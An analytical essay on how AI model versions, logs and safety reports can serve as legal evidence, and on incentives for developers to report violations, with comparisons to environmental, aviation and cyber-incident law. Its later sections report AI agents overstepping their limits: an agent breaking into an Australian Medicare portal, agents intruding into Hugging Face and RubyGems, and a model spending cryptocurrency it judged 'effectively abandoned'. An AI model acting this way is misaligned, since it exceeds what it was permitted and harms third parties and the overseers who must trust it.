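Facchini wants auditors to test whole classes of models, companies to record which version produced each response, and changes to a model to trigger new audits. Auditing a class works well for a bias that many models share, perhaps because they learned it from similar text. It works less well for a refusal rate or a jailbreak, which may depend on one company's safeguards.

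The study covers a single task and concerns bias, not severe risk, so it doesn't show how quickly evidence about dangerous capabilities goes out of date. Facchini's 2025 records don't identify which model version answered, and most of the comparisons between old and new models were a year apart. Each newer model had at most one repeat of the same pitch, too few to measure normal variation properly. These limits don't affect the retirement dates and contract terms, which alone could leave an enforcer with a test result for a model that nobody can test again.

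### Proving that an update made nothing worse

Repeating a 314,000-prompt test after every update would be expensive. A developer could instead try to show that the new version is no worse than the old one, within some tolerance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) illustrates how heavily the result depends on whether a test must show harm to block an update or show an acceptable loss to allow it. Suppose an update lowers a safety score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A developer that may release any update not shown to be harmful will release this one about 56% of the time. A developer that must first show that the loss is within the tolerance will release it less than 0.1% of the time. Finding no evidence of harm in a small test is therefore a poor reason to apply an old safety result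 to a new version.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a way to reduce the human review that the stricter approach requires. If the old and new versions give the same output for a request, the update can't have made that output worse, so reviewers need to check only cases where the outputs differ. Suppose a company replaces the classifier that blocks dangerous requests, and the two versions disagree on at most 2 requests in 100,000. The company then knows, without anyone reading a conversation, that the error rate can't have risen by more than 2 in 100,000. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates needed no human review. When people did have to check outputs, the method typically needed 327 checks, compared with 2,906 for a random sample.

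The method doesn't cover open-ended text that a judge has to score. Two versions of a chatbot will word almost every answer differently, even when both answers are safe. The method could help certify a change to a classifier, but not a change to the chatbot.

Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to raise the rate of harmful answers by 0.1 per 10,000, ten updates could take a model from 0.5 to 1.5 per 10,000 and over the legal limit, even though each one passed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) controls the risk of accepting harmful updates across a whole series, but its guarantee still allows losses within the tolerance. A regulator could prevent this build-up by comparing each version with a fixed earlier one or with the legal limit. Comparing with the limit would also catch an update that is no worse than the previous version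 when that version already exceeded the limit.

### Whether an update cures a violation

If the invented chatbot exceeded the limit in March and the company fixed it in April, the company still broke the law in March. The fix mainly affects the remedy, because a court has less reason to order a company to stop something it has already stopped. But in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a water-pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that stopping doesn't normally end a lawsuit. To end it that way, the company has to make it absolutely clear that the violation could not reasonably be expected to happen again. That would be difficult for a developer that can quickly reverse an update.

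The fix can also affect who may sue. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act did not let private citizens sue over violations that were entirely in the past. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bars the state from suing if the company fixes the violation within 60 days of a formal notice and confirms the fix in writing.

The age of the evidence matters most when the enforcer wants to restrict a model now. Logs from March remain good evidence for a fine for violations that month, even if the developer has since updated the model. They are much weaker grounds for withdrawing the version on sale in June, unless the enforcer can show that the later updates did not fix the problem.

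### What a failed replication proves

A developer accused over a harmful answer will probably send the same prompt again and may get a refusal, but this does little to clear the developer. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 10% of the time. Even if the model had not changed, there would be about a 12% chance that twenty new attempts would all produce safe answers. If the rate were 1%, there would be about a 37% chance that a hundred attempts would all be safe.

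A failed replication is even weaker evidence if the system may have changed. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that a failed replication normally suggests that the original finding was wrong or that the two tests used different methods. With a hosted model, the company may also have changed the system, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. They give the example of xAI's Grok, which reportedly generated sexualised images of minors in late 2025. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version was supposed to fix the problem.

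An enforcer with an authenticated log of the original answer doesn't need to replicate that answer, because the log proves that the model gave it. Replication matters more when the only record is a user's screenshot, or when the dispute is about how often a jailbreak worked. Even a successful replication doesn't prove that the model would have given the same harmful answer last month.

A developer could also benefit from deleting the old version. US federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable, but only if the party that should have kept it meant to deprive the other side of it. Retiring a model on a normal schedule, before anyone expected a lawsuit, would not qualify, so a legislature that wants old versions kept has to require that directly.

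### Counting the days

Some laws impose a penalty for each day of a violation, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would, so the enforcer has to prove when the violation began and ended. Suppose the 50,000 hazardous conversations in the earlier sample, 20 of which had harmful answers, were drawn at random from the whole of March. The sample is strong evidence about the month as a whole, but it includes only about 1,600 conversations a day, and on roughly half the days it would contain no harmful answers. The enforcer therefore could not prove a violation on each of the 31 days separately.

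If the legal limit applies to a monthly average, the law can treat a month over the limit as one violation or as 31, one for each day. In *Atlantic States Legal Foundation v. Tyson Foods* (1990), a water-pollution case, the Eleventh Circuit counted each day of the month as a violation when calculating the maximum penalty. The Clean Air Act takes a different approach. It presumes that a violation continued, and the company must prove when it ended.

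Version records could change the number of days in violation. Suppose the company updated the chatbot halfway through March, and employees read 25,000 conversations from each version. They find 18 harmful answers from the old version (7.2 per 10,000) and 2 from the new one (0.8 per 10,000). The old version was clearly over the limit, while the new one appears to be within it. At $1 million a day, counting only the old version's days could reduce the maximum penalty from $31 million to about $15 million. But if the company had to prove that it had returned to compliance, this sample might not be enough, because the 95% upper bound on the new version's rate is about 2.5 per 10,000.

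Without version records, the enforcer would see only the monthly average and could not tell a company that fixed its model promptly from one that let the problem continue.

### Snapshots, version records and triggered retests

Experts can run new experiments on a preserved snapshot of an old model, for example to check whether a reported jailbreak worked at the time. Facchini notes that Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for as long as the company exists. But when Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a new classifier and left the weights unchanged, so experts couldn't tell from a snapshot of the weights alone how the product's safeguards differed between June and July. A useful snapshot would also include the classifiers, hidden instructions, tools, settings and serving software.

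Exact reproduction may still fail on different hardware. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a verifier can demand identical outputs only if the model, software and processor type are all the same, and must otherwise compare the outputs statistically. Complete copies of dangerous models are also attractive to thieves, so a law might require developers to keep them for only a few years, under strict security. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), which deals with models that help authorise important decisions, proposes recording whether the old model is still available, held by a custodian or gone. It also warns against presuming a replacement is equivalent.

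Putting a version identifier on every response would be much cheaper than keeping every version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers in *Silent Updates* and found that all nine offer dated or versioned model names, and seven publish measurements of their models' safety. Only Anthropic identified the exact version it had evaluated, and not for every result. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering them was the one in the safety report.

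An identifier is useful only if people know what it covers. OpenAI's codes change so often, and with so little explanation, that a court could learn little from them. A label can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same version label throughout Facchini's audit, yet its measured bias towards elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. Facchini couldn't say whether the change was real or noise. A regulator could require each identifier to cover the whole system, including safeguards, and require the developer to keep a dated register of what changed between identifiers.

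The developer could still attach a false identifier. The cloud company Replicate makes this harder by deriving each identifier from a digital fingerprint of the deployed model, so a changed model gets a different one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method, in which special hardware signs each response to certify the configuration that produced it. This would work even if the developer tried to hide a change, as long as the developer didn't control the certification system. But the equipment would be expensive at commercial scale, and the developer would have to cooperate.

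Outsiders can try to identify a model from its answers, but they risk accusing an honest company. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing methods either raise false alarms after permitted changes, such as a new hidden instruction, or miss models derived from the one advertised. It proposes listing the permitted configurations in advance and checking whether any of them can explain all the evidence.

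Tamper-evident logs that record the model version in each entry are probably the most worthwhile evidence to keep for proving past violations, because they show directly what the model told users. An enforcer who has these logs needs a snapshot of the model only when the dispute depends on something users didn't try.

Retests after a change help keep evidence about the product up to date. Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different changes. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, and a smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A developer that changed a component, such as a classifier or hidden instruction, would have to disclose the change within a set time. This approach is more sensible than retesting every time the server code changes, which could mean hundreds of tests a year. However, they offer their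 numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they acknowledge that a developer could keep its scores steady on the prompts used to detect drift while the model changed elsewhere.

A regulator shouldn't rely only on developers to say when a retest is due. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks of one service with their method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so a regulator could easily watch every major model and demand an explanation when the probabilities shift. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on a large marketplace for AI models returned the necessary probabilities. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers also had terms of use that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it. A law could require developers to provide the probabilities to the regulator and permit this monitoring.

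## Whether using safety reports as proof discourages reporting

Developers hold most of the logs, version records and internal accounts that could settle a dispute about a model, and they decide how much of this evidence to create and keep. The company in the invented chatbot case is in trouble only because its employees read samples of real conversations. If a developer's own records can prove that it broke the law, its lawyers have a reason to recommend taking smaller samples, deleting records sooner and writing fewer reports.

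The risk of discouraging reporting is one of the better arguments for an exclusive test, because a company can safely keep records that can't be used to prove a violation. But Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, list legal liability, closer attention from regulators, damage to reputation and loss of ground to competitors as reasons a developer might keep quiet about a harmful event. A rule about evidence can reduce the legal risk, but reporting a failure can still damage the company's reputation.

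### When reporting costs less than silence

Suppose a developer discovers an incident showing that it broke its safety framework, and the fine for that is F. If it reports the incident, it pays F. If it hides the incident, the regulator finds out anyway with probability q and adds a penalty C for the concealment. Reporting is cheaper when

F < q × (F + C).

Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for departing from its framework and up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident. If each fine is $1 million and a developer caught concealing an incident pays both, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the chance is 20%, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $4 million. This calculation may understate the incentive to report, since a developer that reports may not receive the full fine.

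A legislature can raise C, raise q, or charge less to companies that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a discount need not weaken deterrence. With a 20% chance of discovery and no concealment penalty, a company that hides a violation carrying a $1 million penalty pays $200,000 on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than $200,000 for reported violations, companies will report them, and breaking the rule will cost about as much as before.

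All this assumes that the developer knows about the incident. Reporting duties usually begin only once it does, so a heavy penalty for concealing incidents may encourage it not to look for them. A law can prevent this only by also requiring developers to look, for example by specifying how many conversations they must review and how long they must keep them.

Audits and whistleblowers make problems more likely to be discovered, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would give verifiers their own reason to report them. Under the July US House text of the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill would also let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but unlike SB 53, it doesn't protect employees who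 report from being fired.

Outsiders can report too, for instance through FLARE-AI, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports at launch (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). These checks work best when an incident harms someone outside the company. They are much weaker when a model misbehaves in a private test and only a few employees see the log.

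### Self-reported pollution under the Clean Water Act

The US Clean Water Act relies on companies to report their own violations. A factory that discharges pollutants into a river needs a permit, which sets limits and specifies what to measure, how often and by which method. The company files the results in discharge monitoring reports, often monthly. The public can read these reports, and both the government and private citizens can sue over the violations in them. Since they don't have to prove intent or carelessness, a report of 120 units against a limit of 100 is almost enough to prove a violation.

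Courts disagree about whether a company can contest its own figures. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), an environmental group used Union Oil's own reports to prove violations at a refinery near San Francisco. The company blamed some of the high readings on sampling error, and the trial judge accepted this. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision, holding that a company may not challenge its own reports by showing sampling error. It reasoned that Congress had wanted these cases to be quick and simple, and that allowing the excuse would reward sloppy laboratory work. In 1988 the Supreme Court set the judgment aside and sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Gwaltney*, the ruling on wholly past violations. The Ninth Circuit then reinstated its decision.

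The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004). A Pennsylvania steelmaker argued that laboratory mistakes had made its zinc discharges look higher than they were. The trial court refused to consider this defence and later imposed a penalty of more than $8 million for all the company's violations. The appeals court held that the company could raise the defence, because the Act's limits apply to what a company actually discharges. A company that overstates its discharges may have broken its duty to monitor accurately, but it hasn't exceeded the limit. The report still counts against the company until it proves the error.

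*Allegheny Ludlum* is the better model for AI. Laboratories measure zinc by an approved method, whereas most of a classifier's flags may be false alarms. In the earlier example, only about 900 of a compliant developer's 10,899 flagged answers were harmful. If the *Union Oil* rule bound the developer to the larger number, the developer would be foolish to report flags at all. Letting developers contest their figures will lengthen some trials, but a regulator can limit this by asking for human review results along with the raw count. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer amend an incident report, so it can at least correct mistakes promptly.

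The Clean Water Act also limits the incentive to stop measuring. The permit fixes the sampling schedule, and anyone who knowingly falsifies a report or tampers with a monitor can go to prison for up to two years. Under EPA's regulations, a company that samples more often than its permit requires, using an approved method, must report the extra results. This rule stops the company from reporting only its best samples, but it also makes voluntary sampling risky, which is the same problem the AI developer faces.

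Some evidence suggests that inspections support self-reporting. Laplante and Rilstone (1996), in *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec*, found that inspections led mills to report more regularly and reduced the amount of pollution they reported. However, the pollution figures came from the mills themselves, so actual pollution may have fallen by less than they reported.

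### What aviation protects

Aviation regulators treat many voluntary reports differently. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but the space agency NASA has run it since 1976 because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports.

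An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. Accidents and crimes fall outside the programme, and NASA passes reports of them on with the names attached. The FAA can still prove the same violation from other evidence, such as radar records. It will then waive the fine or licence suspension if

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
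- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years, and
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

People often call this immunity, but the FAA can still record a finding that the person broke the rule.

The waiver is for individuals, but the defendant in an AI case would normally be a company, so a closer comparison is the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for airlines and other regulated businesses. The FAA forgoes a civil penalty if the company reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and carries out a lasting fix. A regulator that rewards disclosure has to check that the danger has ended. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes, and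 an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying them. Two FAA inspectors exposed this, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

Accident investigations have a separate protection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it does not regulate airlines. Federal law forbids anyone to use its accident reports as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages. This ban covers the report containing the board's analysis and its conclusion about the probable cause, but NTSB regulations allow courts to admit individual investigators' factual reports. By its wording, the statute also does not cover criminal prosecutions or government penalties. Wreckage, maintenance records and witnesses are available to everyone, although there are special limits on obtaining cockpit recordings.

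The clearest measured effect on reporting comes from Denmark. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported within 72 hours from punishment, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage and substance abuse. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, states that reports in Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the protection together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reports to the American system also rose, from about 400 a month in its early days to several thousand, but air traffic expanded and reporting became easier over those decades.

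Even when voluntary systems protect the people who report, they can still miss events and receive incomplete information, according to research cited by Gailmard and colleagues. In their survey of 11 US reporting systems, the drug-safety schemes protect healthcare providers who report voluntarily, while manufacturers must report by law. An AI law could likewise require developers to report severe incidents and protect users or employees who volunteer information.

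### Use limits in the cyber-incident law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies to report cyber incidents and limits how those reports can be used. Under rules written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), companies in sectors such as energy and transport must report major incidents within 72 hours.

Federal, state and local governments may not use information obtained solely through such a report to regulate or penalise the company. A regulator is exempt if it expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. The Act also keeps the report itself, and any document created solely to prepare it, out of evidence and pre-trial disclosure in court and regulatory proceedings.

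The words "solely" and "sole purpose" limit this protection. An enforcer can still demand the company's server logs and the emails its staff wrote during the attack, because those existed for other reasons. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena it and may pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators if those answers might justify a case. CIRCIA therefore gives companies a legal advantage for reporting on time without letting them hide the underlying evidence.

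### What the AI laws protect

Current AI laws mostly provide for confidentiality, which controls who can read a report. Limits on how an enforcer can use the report are a separate protection.

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public-records law, so journalists and private litigants can't get them through a public-records request. Under the Clean Water Act, by contrast, citizens can build a case from published reports. The SB 53 section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and safety. From January 2027, the Office must also publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. The section doesn't stop the Attorney General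 from using a report to prove a violation.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model. To keep a filed report out of an enforcement case there, a developer would need a provision that explicitly excludes it, because confidentiality alone would not be enough.

The FRONTIER Act would let only officials who need the information see incident reports. But state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and those who did could also sue over violations of the bill's transparency and reporting rules. The bill doesn't bar using the reports as evidence. It explicitly exempts verifiers' assessments and supporting materials, but not incident reports, from the federal freedom-of-information law. A general exemption for confidential business information might still cover some incident reports.

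The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not bar the Commission from using an incident report against the company that filed it. Under the free evaluation of evidence, the report would carry as much weight as it merited. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, providers following the EU's code of practice send incident reports to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The AI Office would therefore both receive the report and build the case.

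Developers have little constitutional protection from these duties. In the United States, the privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not corporations. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand documents and facts that incriminate a company but may not force it to admit an infringement. Courts would probably apply the same limit to requests under the AI Act.

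### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI has published potentially damaging accounts of its own models without any promise of immunity. On 16 September 2026 it released six cases along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on disclosing when models act against their developers' intentions. Employees can flag possible cases, and safety teams investigate them and decide which to publish, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) adds that a case can qualify even if it harmed nobody and was not part of a pattern.

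By 16 October there were 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of these only in August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to finish a test. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI published this record even though an enforcer would find it useful as evidence.

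This shows that the risk of legal use doesn't prevent all disclosure, but it isn't strong evidence of what a developer would do under less pressure. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and The Next Web reports that 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. These events had made it riskier for the company to stay silent about similar cases. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

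OpenAI warned that its reports are not a full list and do not measure how often models misbehave. A count of 19 could mean that its models misbehave more than a rival's, or that OpenAI looked harder for misbehavior. If a regulator treated the company with the longest list as the worst offender, other companies would learn to keep their lists short.

A developer may also keep quiet because it doesn't think an event is reportable. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, and the company's leaders reportedly knew weeks before the public did. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, not as a security incident, and a spokesperson denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The Next Web points out that the episode doesn't clearly fit the incident categories in the EU's code. A clearer definition of a reportable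 incident might have solved that problem, but immunity would not have.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and read both public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts released to the Australian parliament:

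| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a retrospective review of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
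| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been informed |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the delay from 18 June, the US date. By Australian dates the delay was 83 days, with up to 54 before OpenAI documented the breach and at least 29 after. The two periods raise different questions about incentives. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach during the first period, so a stronger duty to report would not have helped then, though better monitoring might have. During the second, it knew but had not told the victim.

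OpenAI attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, and a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. Fear of prosecution could have delayed the company, but so could an honest investigation or poor procedures. According to Tom's Hardware, Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that its protocols "were not up to scratch". The government's own nine-day delay shows that people can be slow to pass on a warning even when they don't risk a fine.

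OpenAI's disclosure policy, published six days after the email, did not mention the Medicare breach. Under the policy, cases affecting third parties go on a slower track, though OpenAI promises an initial notice as soon as possible. There are good reasons to delay publishing details until a victim has fixed a vulnerability, but they don't apply to notifying the victim.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents months after they happened. None of this isolates the effect of legal risk. Even if OpenAI published fewer cases after California sued it in November, the lawsuit might not be the cause. The company had also cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, which should prevent many such incidents.

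### Protecting the report, reducing the penalty or separating the bodies

A legislature could protect the report but not the underlying facts, as CIRCIA does. The developer could then write frankly about what went wrong, and the enforcer would have to prove the violation from logs, messages and witnesses. This works only if those records exist and the enforcer can get them, so the law would have to require the developer to keep them. The law should also say whether the enforcer may use the report to find other evidence, and allowing this is safer. Suppose the chatbot company reports a surge of harmful answers on 3 March, and the regulator uses that date to request the logs. If the law protected evidence derived from the report, as the FAA's rule does for pilots, the regulator couldn't use those logs as proof. One early report could then shield nearly all the evidence, because almost all evidence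 about an AI model comes from its developer.

Another approach is to reduce penalties for companies that report violations promptly. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days of discovery and fixes it promptly. The company may still have to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that cause serious harm and those found through monitoring the law already requires. On the Medicare timeline, at least 29 days passed between discovery and notification, so OpenAI would have missed a 21-day deadline.

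In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied which facilities used the EPA's policy. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if their state gave immunity for disclosed violations. Both findings fit the formula above, in which reporting becomes more attractive as the chance of being caught rises or the penalty for confessing falls. Reducing penalties for AI developers that report their own violations would probably achieve little if regulators rarely found violations themselves.

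A legislature could also assign the study of incidents to a body with no power to punish, as aviation does with NASA and the NTSB. An AI investigation board could have the power to demand records and interview staff, but not to fine anyone. California has two separate offices, but reports can pass between them, so a developer has little reason to treat the Office of Emergency Services as neutral. Separation costs more, and the enforcer may have to repeat much of the investigation.

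Whichever approach a legislature chose, it could protect a reporting company from fines while still allowing officials to restrict the model. If a report shows that a model is about to help someone cause mass harm, officials need to be free to use the report itself as grounds for stopping the model.
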